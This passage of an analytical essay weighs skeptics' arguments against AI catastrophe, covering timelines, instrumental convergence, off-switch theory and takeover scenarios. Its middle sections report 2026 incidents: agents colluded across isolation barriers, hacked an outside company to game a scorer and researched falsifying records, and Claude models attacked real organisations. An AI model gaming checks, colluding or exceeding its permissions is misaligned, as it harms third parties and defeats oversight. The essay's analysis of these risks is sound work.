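AGI that arrives in 2099 has little time to cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the second factor should be somewhat lower for late arrivals. This lowers the overall estimate only slightly. If any catastrophe took 20 years to unfold, only AGI built by 2080 would count, and the estimate would fall from 4% to about 3%.

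A later median lowers p(doom) less than one might expect. If the median is 2300, the date Brooks wished he had given, and the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the chance of AGI by 2100 is still 17% and p(doom) is 1.7%. For the date alone to bring p(doom) down to 0.01%, with the second factor still at 10%, the median would have to be about 51,000 years away.

### How certain the date would have to be

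A skeptic can fairly object to the constant yearly chance, which makes AGI as likely to arrive next year as in any later year, provided it has not arrived before then. Hanson's argument that progress comes in many small steps leads to the same objection. He told AI Impacts that if progress happens this way, AGI would take perhaps 10% more or less time than expected.

A log-normal forecast can represent this view. It is a bell curve drawn on a scale of ratios, so that AGI taking half as long as the median is as likely as its taking twice as long or more. With a median of 100 years,

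P(AGI within t years) = Φ(ln(t/100) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how wide the forecast is. Φ equals 1% at −2.33, and ln(74/100) is −0.30, so AGI by 2100 has a 1% chance only if σ is about 0.13. The forecaster must then be 68% sure that AGI will arrive between 88 and 114 years from now.

| 68% range for AGI | Chance of AGI by 2100 | P(doom) by 2100, at 10% given AGI |
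|---|---|---|
| 91 to 110 years | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 88 to 114 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| 67 to 150 years | 23% | 2.3% |
| 50 to 200 years | 33% | 3.3% |
| 33 to 300 years | 39% | 3.9% |

Hanson's range of "10% less or 10% more" would be narrow enough, but it is hard to know how many steps remain. If AGI needs exactly 100 more advances, one after another, with an average wait of one year for each, the chance of finishing by 2100 is only about 0.2%. But if 50, 100 and 200 remaining advances are equally likely, the chance rises to about 33%, nearly all of it from the case with 50. Experienced researchers' estimates of the remaining distance are too rough to distinguish these cases.

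Other forecasters claim far less precision. Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that in the research group Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading timelines, every range meant to hold 80% of the probability was at least 50 years wide. The skeptic's 1% forecast has an 80% range of 33 years, although its date is much further away. Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 years to 100, so he too gives some weight to the skeptic's date. He compares officials who pick the timeline they like best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because no eruption is also a credible outcome.

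A later median date for AGI relaxes the requirement. Someone whose median is 2300, and who is 68% sure that the wait will be within a factor of two of that estimate, gives AGI about a 3% chance of arriving by 2100. If the chance of doom given AGI is 10%, p(doom) by 2100 is 0.3%, which is still 30 times LeCun's limit.

### Doubt about the argument itself

All these calculations assume that the skeptic's reasons for a late date are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters so much for very small risks. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is correct. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

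P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a safety report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flawed report leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%.

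Serious errors are not rare, even among careful people. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, ran for five years on the basis of a flawed safety argument. The argument was that natural collisions of the same kind had never destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be alive to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, but it can't justify extreme confidence in that conclusion until somebody repairs the flaw.

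Now suppose that a skeptic is 95% sure of an argument that puts p(doom) by 2100 at zero, and gives 5% to a view such as Ord's, on which the risk is 10%. Then

P(doom) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%

To reach a 0.01% probability of catastrophe, the skeptic would have to give the rival view at most a one in a thousand chance of being right. AI forecasts have not been accurate enough to justify that much confidence. For example, researchers predicted that progress in mathematics would come much later than it did.

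Uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate that is already almost zero can hardly fall further. The skeptic has a better chance of reducing the doubt by adding independent arguments, as Ord and colleagues recommend. The case that the Large Hadron Collider would not create a dangerous black hole had three layers, each of which would hold even if the ones before it failed. The arguments for a late AGI are less independent. Hanson's estimate and Brooks's both rely heavily on experienced researchers' sense of how much remains to be done, so if that sense is wrong, both fail.

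### Whether any alarming theory can set the floor

The skeptic can reasonably reply that if a 5% credence is enough to produce a p(doom) of 0.5%, anyone can raise everyone's estimate by inventing a frightening theory and asking for a little credence in it. Giving 1% credence to a theory on which doom is certain makes p(doom) at least 1%. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and describes stakes so large that even a tiny chance that they are real seems to justify handing it over.

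Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can calculate the 5%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they note that astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory. A model also can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, so forecasters have to guess it.

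Exaggerated guesses are also very hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI based on such estimates.

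Ord and colleagues anticipated the worry about a floor. For a theory of disaster to count against an act, it needs a plausible mechanism and some reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other. Their principle therefore doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that it won't end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Theories that contradict each other also have to share 100% of a person's credence, so inventing more of them does not increase the total.

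The size of the probability also matters. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that one in ten billion may be small enough to raise Pascal's problem, but that one in a thousand is not. The example above gives a higher probability, one in 200. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. It adds that decisions about risk often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice.

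Narayanan and Kapoor are right that repeating the 5% does not justify it. But their objection applies at least as strongly to an estimate of 0.01%, which would require much more precise knowledge of the same unprecedented event. If no one can justify a number, an honest estimate is a wide range. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that work across a range of possible risks and still do some good if the risk is negligible. They do not argue for a near-zero estimate.

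### By 2100, or ever

The period an estimate covers can affect the probability of catastrophe as much as the date of AGI does. The next table keeps the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 10%, excludes the other pathways, and assumes that AGI arrives eventually.

| P(doom) by | Constant yearly chance, median 100 years | 68% range of 88 to 114 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 0.7% | about 0% |
| 2100 | 4% | 0.1% |
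| 2200 | 7% | 10% |
| Ever | 10% | 10% |

The forecaster with the narrow range puts the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at a hundredth of the probability by 2200, but both forecasters give 10% for all time. A later arrival of AGI moves risk out of this century, and it lowers the total risk only if the extra years make AGI safer or prevent it altogether.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk from asteroids, builds up for as long as people are exposed to it. Superintelligence is a step risk, which is concentrated around one event. Delaying superintelligence does not by itself make it less dangerous, but safety research done in the meantime might. The paper guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year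 of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, so the problem would take 50 years to solve.

These are guesses, but they can be used to estimate how much a delay lowers the risk. The total risk is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year times the risk that remains by then, summed over all years. Taking 50% as the risk if AGI arrived today gives the following totals.

| Forecast for AGI | Safety research starts | Risk over all time |
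|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance, median 20 years | Now | 26% |
| Constant yearly chance, median 100 years | Now | 8% |
| Constant yearly chance, median 100 years | In 30 years | 16% |
| 68% range of 88 to 114 years | In 30 years | 0.2% |

In this model, a late date for AGI greatly reduces the probability of catastrophe, provided that people use the time. Even if research starts now and the median date is a century away, the probability is still 8%, because AGI has a 29% chance of arriving before the research is done. Delaying the research by 30 years doubles the risk, unless the forecaster is nearly certain of the date, in which case the delay adds almost no risk.

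Delay also carries risk, since other dangers continue in the meantime. The paper uses Ord's estimates of existential risk per century, which are about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These risks are tiny compared with a gain from delay of one percentage point a year. Engineered pathogens and other future technologies could change the balance, because a safe superintelligence might help people survive them.

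### Whether to wait

Hanson thinks that most of the work on AI safety should wait. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he argues that engineers have usually learned to control a technology by studying how it does particular jobs, and that money invested now will pay for much more analysis later. At 5% a year above inflation, $1 million becomes about $50 million in 80 years. By then, researchers would also know what the machines are like.

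In the AI Impacts interview, he compared early safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. He would keep perhaps ten to a hundred people thinking about the problem in general, partly so that somebody notices when the time comes to do more. He also worries that after decades of premature warnings, the public will ignore a real one.

Wei Dai replied to Hanson's view in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Dai thinks the safest methods may depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve even if people start now, in which case waiting for a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. In the discussion that followed, Hanson answered that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time, and doubted the philosophy would help much once people could see the actual systems. Another participant argued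 that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast.

Hanson's investment argument works best for things that money can buy quickly, such as computers and testing, and less well for trained people and for research in which each result depends on the one before. Ord separates these cases in an earlier paper on the timing of work against existential risk. Efforts such as choosing a direction and helping a field grow are worth more early, while others are worth more once the danger is close and easier to see.

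In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that AI governance was an unfamiliar idea when he met one of its founders ten years ago, and that it now employs hundreds of people. A field that takes a decade to build would be of little use if work on it began only after a warning five years ahead. He also shows that early work can be worthwhile despite a lot of doubt about when transformative AI will arrive. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value.

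The example of the year 1000 has also become less apt since 2019. People in the year 1000 had no reactor or smartphone to examine, but researchers today can study systems that write software and have broken out of their test environments. Hanson's standard is to deal with concrete problems as they appear, and by that standard some of the work is already due. He could still say that these systems are too unlike AGI for the lessons to carry over.

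### The part the date cannot supply

If catastrophe has a 10% chance once AGI exists, a late arrival date would have to divide that risk by 1,000 to bring p(doom) by 2100 down to 0.01%. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, a median arrival date a century from now divides the risk by 2.5, and a median of 2300 divides it by about six. Reducing it much further requires near-certainty that AGI won't arrive by 2100, and the methods behind the late dates are too rough to justify that. Many forecasters with a very low p(doom) also expect powerful AI before 2100, so a late date can't explain their low estimates.

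If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is a century away, the remaining factor of 400 has to come from believing that AGI would almost never cause a catastrophe. The skeptic also has to show that pathways without AGI add almost nothing to the risk. Both claims are about particular dangers, which the skeptic has to rule out one at a time.

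## Why skeptics rule out an AI takeover

People who talk about "AI doom" most often mean a takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and end up ruling or killing everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) names takeover as one of two broad routes to catastrophe that experts worry about, along with people using AI as a weapon. The danger got wide news coverage in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance above 10% within ten years and admitting that Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superintelligence share human goals.

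### The argument for a takeover

The best-known version is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than people at everything, and that succeeding would end life on Earth. The reasoning behind such claims has five steps.

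1. Developers do not write a model's goals. They reward behaviour that scores well in training, and many different goals can produce the same scores.
2. As models grow more capable and work longer without supervision, some will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and freedom of action, and a system that people have shut down cannot reach its goal at all. A capable system therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist correction.
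4. It also has a reason to behave well for as long as people can still stop it, so tests may miss the problem.
5. Once such systems are more capable than the people opposing them, they take control. People lose their say over the future, or die because the machines have other uses for the land and energy that people need.

None of this requires hatred. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing land for crops, without bearing them any ill will.

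Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of the conclusion, which makes their position easy to attack, but a skeptic must also answer people who are much less sure. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, puts the probability of the conclusion at about 8%. To reach the 1 in 4,000 that a near-zero p(doom) requires, the skeptic must either give every step less than about a 20% chance or find one step that almost certainly fails.

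In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book's arguments are not rooted in evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they are not skeptics about the technology. Their objection was stronger in November 2025 than it is now, because the events of 2026 provided evidence about steps 2 and 3. There is still no direct evidence about step 5, and nobody could safely run an experiment to get it.

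### Machines without wants

Marc Andreessen rejects step 2 of the argument. In a 2023 essay quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being that evolution has prepared to fight for survival. Fortune (2023) quotes his conclusion that AI has no wants or goals and will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

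According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, LeCun thinks the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. Apes that competed successfully for rank left more descendants, and people inherited some of their drives, but a language model has no such ancestors. LeCun expects future systems to have goals, but with guardrails.

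He is probably right about where human ambition comes from. But step 3 needs no ambition. Suppose that an agent gets V points for finishing a task, and that there is a probability p that somebody switches it off first. By its own scoring, the agent does better to disable the switch whenever

p × V > c

where c is whatever disabling the switch costs it. If the task is worth 100 points and the chance of a shutdown is 10%, disabling the switch gains 10 points. If nobody thought to penalise that action, c is close to zero and the agent comes out ahead. Desire, life and evolution do not appear in the calculation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the general argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

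The formula also shows when the argument fails. The argument applies only if an agent represents the off switch, can act on it and plans far enough ahead for the shutdown to matter. A chess program never defends its power cable, because its calculations cover only the board. An agent that can write code and use the internet for a day may meet all three conditions. Designers can also raise c. In a 2019 online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, LeCun argued that any competent designer would keep a way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved. On this argument, the subgoals can arise, and safety depends on engineers suppressing them.

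### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and did not know that some of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents set up a communication channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

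The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, judged the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts, relying mainly on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing tasks that had no solution. They recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and they believed the scorer would check whether they had solved a task in the intended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

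Andreessen's argument rules out this behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to break into another company or given them a desire for power. They were trying to pass a test, and the attack looked useful for that.

One finding supports LeCun, though. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or took risks that could make them fail, to gather information for the others. A creature with an evolved survival instinct would be less likely to do that. The finding is reassuring about survival instincts but much less so about control, since the agents did harm without any such instinct and cooperated across barriers meant to separate them.

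The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much text to read that they left much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents under investigation did extensive research into falsifying records of their work, but seldom seemed motivated to deceive people and nearly always targeted the scorer.

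Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July show why a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish its motives. In all three, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, and Anthropic at first thought they believed this.

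In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had changed the evidence shown to the model at particular points in the transcripts and let it continue from there. With Claude Mythos 5, stronger hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The company concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

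The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic describes the two faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. This is reassuring for people who fear that AI will scheme, but in the same assessment Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a simulated version of the exercise. For two newer models, the figure was about 30%.

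LeCun blamed leaky test environments for the year's incidents, and he has a point: Anthropic agrees that its four cases would not have happened in sealed environments. But a leak only explains how the agents got out, not why they attacked what they found outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a further case that a leak can't explain. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

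The incidents fall well short of a takeover. All of these agents were doing hacking exercises, Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards included in its products, and nobody found an agent planning beyond the end of its task. The incidents confirm, for small, short tasks, the claim in Step 3 that harmful subgoals can come from ordinary goals. No test has yet shown whether a more capable system would form such subgoals and resist its owners over months or years.

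### Switching it off, or building it to obey

Andreessen holds that AI, like any other technology, stays under human control. Most skeptics reason that computers need electricity and people can cut it off. Gary Marcus writes that even discussing a takeover requires suspending disbelief about unplugging the machines.

This is largely correct for the systems of 2026. They run in data centres that companies own, and when OpenAI stops an agent, it stays stopped. But somebody has to know there is a reason to stop it, and in the incidents below the off switch worked but was of little use because people didn't know what was happening. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic reported took place in January, and the company discovered it in August. The runs behind the four break-ins lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. At OpenAI, agents opened their main message channel on 8 July, began the attack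 on the 11th, and wound down on the 12th only after many of their runs had ended, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

Better monitoring would help. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block such behaviour. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated.

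An off switch can also become too damaging to use. A company can turn off a test agent without doing harm, but a bank that has moved its payments to AI, or an army that has done the same with its air defences, would do great damage by cutting the power. It would need to be very sure of the danger first. People can become this dependent through a series of sensible purchases, without losing a fight.

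LeCun puts more weight on design. According to Park 박, he said in Seoul in October that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also thinks that gradual progress rules out a sudden takeover. Gradual progress would give people time to correct mistakes while systems are still weak, but this helps only if they act on what they see. It would also give them time to become dependent on the systems.

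His comparison with jets is reasonable as far as engineering goes. Aviation became safe because investigators examined every crash and designers fixed what they found. But a jet never behaves differently because an inspector is watching, whereas the OpenAI agents spent days looking for ways to mislead their scorer. Learning from failures this way also requires that they be survivable.

There is some theory on LeCun's side. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley described conditions under which a machine would leave its own off switch alone. The machine is considering an action whose value to people, U, it does not know. If it acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average value. If it first lets a person decide, and the person allows only good actions, it can expect

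E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U]

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 6, because the person blocks the bad cases. A machine built this way has a reason to keep the switch working.

The machine has no reason to ask people if it is certain of its own judgement. The reason also weakens as people make more mistakes. In this example, if a person misjudges 40% of cases, asking is worth 2, the same as acting alone. A machine that is far better than people at judging consequences would therefore have less reason to ask them. The result proves that obedience and intelligence are compatible in principle, but it does not show how to train a large model to be uncertain in the right way.

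### Intelligence and power

Other skeptics accept that a machine may be clever and disobedient but deny that this would make it dangerous. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve any goal, then the claim that a superintelligence would win every conflict follows from the definition rather than from anything known about machines.

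A clever machine would still have to deal with a slow world. Drugs take time to act, factories take years to build, and governments are slower still. If thinking takes up a share f of a project and AI speeds up the thinking by a factor of s, then

new duration = old duration × ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a ten-year project is 40% thinking and 60% experiments and construction, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over six years to finish it. An AI that needed a new weapon or a new industry to win would have to work on it for years without anybody noticing.

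The formula holds the experiments fixed, which favors the skeptic because a better scientist needs fewer experiments and can run more of them in parallel. But faster computing alone does not remove the delay, which is a good argument against stories in which an AI takes over the world within days of its creation.

The argument that intelligence is not power is weaker against an AI that works through existing people and institutions. Dictators don't need great physical strength to control a country, because other people carry out their orders for money or out of fear or belief. An AI with access to money could hire people over the internet who never learned whom they were working for. In a slow takeover, it would not need to seize control, because companies and governments would give it control voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also separate intelligence from power, conclude that people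 should concentrate on limiting the power they give to AI. Their advice makes sense only if giving AI too much power would be dangerous.

A reader of The Argument offered a different example. People are far cleverer than *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, and would be glad to see it gone, yet they are nowhere near eliminating it. The example shows that a large advantage in intelligence does not guarantee victory. But mosquitoes breed in days and don't depend on power stations or supermarkets. People are more like Steller's sea cow, a large, slow-breeding animal that hunters wiped out within about thirty years after Europeans discovered it, although people, unlike sea cows, can read about the danger and organise against it.

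Whether an AI could take over depends on both its skill and its starting position. The strongest chess engine beats every grandmaster, but it would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only a king and a pawn. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions that the book leaves open. The answer depends largely on how much power people have given the AI by then.

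### The difficulty of killing everyone

Marcus published the clearest version of the last objection on 10 September 2026, during the uproar over Coxon. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or anytime soon, though he grants that they will presumably be superintelligent eventually. But even if they had superintelligence and a motive, he writes, somebody would still have to explain how the two would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and he has never seen anyone in that movement do so with any sophistication. He thinks they are imagining a war without knowing anything about how war works. He found the extinction chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing.

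Marcus also blames a decade of warnings about doom for attracting investors to the leading AI companies and making those companies more powerful, which he considers a danger in itself. He may be right, but the effects of the warnings have no bearing on whether they are correct.

Marcus's claim is narrower than total skepticism. His headline denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but he says in the post that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes his earlier reaction to Coxon's account of thinking inside the laboratories, which he called disconcerting and plausible, though he disagreed about the timing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book.

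An old reply to the demand for details is that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move, so people's failure to describe a superintelligence's plan is poor evidence that it has none. This is true, but it lets people argue for a takeover without saying anything that others could check. Confidence about the chess game comes from thousands of finished games, and we have no such record of wars between people and machines.

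In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War, tried to work out in detail whether AI could wipe out humanity. The Sociable described the report in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), and Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work with an engineer and a mathematician, explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

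They started from the skeptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for counterexamples. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough. They also set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They then worked through three ways of doing it.

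| Scenario | What RAND found | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not extinction | Even all 12,000 or so warheads would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered pandemics | A plausible threat of extinction | A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone infected, but isolated communities would have to die too |
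| Ordinary climate change | Not extinction | People would move to places that stayed habitable, as far as the poles |
| Deliberate warming with far stronger greenhouse gases | Could leave nowhere habitable | A few hundred megatons would be enough, less than the world's yearly output of plastic |

The size of the human population supports the skeptics' view. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. None of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the people who maintained it had died.

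Skeptics can cite the report to argue that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not that it is impossible, because the team expected to find no credible route and found two. Vermeer writes that it would not be absurd to say AI could kill everyone, and that somebody could plausibly build a system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development, since people care about its benefits, but recommends safety research, better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons.

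The report is only a partial answer to Marcus. It shows that an account of annihilation can survive serious examination by people who doubted it, but it has no evidence that an AI would acquire the four abilities, and Marcus could reasonably say that acquiring them is the hard part.

Both of them also set a higher bar than p(doom) does. A permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, and conquerors rarely kill everybody. In May 1940 the Netherlands capitulated after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors. The example is imperfect because the German army was already in the country and could enforce the surrender. An AI would need an equivalent, either robots or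 a large number of people willing to obey it.

### If AGI arrived tomorrow

Some of these dismissals rely on the distance of AGI without mentioning it, while others would hold on the day it appeared.

| Dismissal | If AGI arrived tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Machines have no wants (Andreessen, LeCun) | The claim does not depend on a date, but ordinary tasks have already produced harmful subgoals |
| AI is not smart enough to take control (LeCun) | It would no longer be true |
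| Engineers will build it to obey (LeCun) | It would fail for now, because the designs he has in mind are unfinished |
| People can switch it off (Andreessen) | It would mostly hold, provided that somebody noticed in time |
| Intelligence is not power (Reason) | It would hold, and would be at its strongest |
| Killing everyone is very hard (Marcus, RAND) | It would hold, partly because the AI would still need people to keep it running |

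Of the skeptics' arguments, LeCun's depends the most on AGI not arriving soon. He is confident because today's systems are weak and because he expects better ones to come with guardrails. Neither reason would hold if AGI came early from the language models he dislikes.

The limits on an AGI's physical power, by contrast, weaken with each decade of automation. An AGI that appeared now would find few capable robots and would need people to run its power stations and chip factories, so it would have good reason to keep those people alive. A skeptic who expects AGI in 2126 therefore can't take much comfort from an AGI's physical weakness in 2026, unless people keep control of factories, armies and power grids until then.

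## Dangers that do not need human-level AI

Criminals can use today's models to attack people, and governments can give these models jobs that the models do badly. These risks do not shrink if AGI arrives late, so a near-zero p(doom) also depends on link 6 of the skeptic's argument, that dangers that do not require AGI cannot end humanity.

More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025. They agreed with the skeptics that current systems were not capable enough to escape human control permanently. But they found growing real-world evidence for several other risks. The evidence was strong for criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks and much weaker for biological weapons, where laws and secrecy limit what researchers can test and publish.

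### Help with biological weapons

Biological attacks are rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim explains that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. The fear is that AI will supply the expertise. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warns in the same article that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people.

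Models now beat specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 31% on a similar test about human pathogens, while 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam the highest.

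Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models help novices with biology, which a model's own score does not show. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave eight sets of computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90% said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not using them as effectively as possible.

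The skeptic's strongest evidence is a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers gave them goals and equipment but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

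Few people had expected this result. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 27% success with language models and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, forecasting 40% with the models and 30% without. Evidently, experts can misjudge how much a chatbot will help a beginner in their field.

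But the trial does not show that the models were useless. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though they could not rule out a small negative effect. A larger share of AI users than of other participants also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

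Researchers also disagree about why so many participants failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by working with their hands. If so, better models would not help much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this explanation with the notebooks and chat logs from one task, which began with planning at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as completing a key planning step, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. The notebooks showed that just 29 had entered the laboratory with a workable plan, so the success rate in the laboratory may have been as high as 41%.

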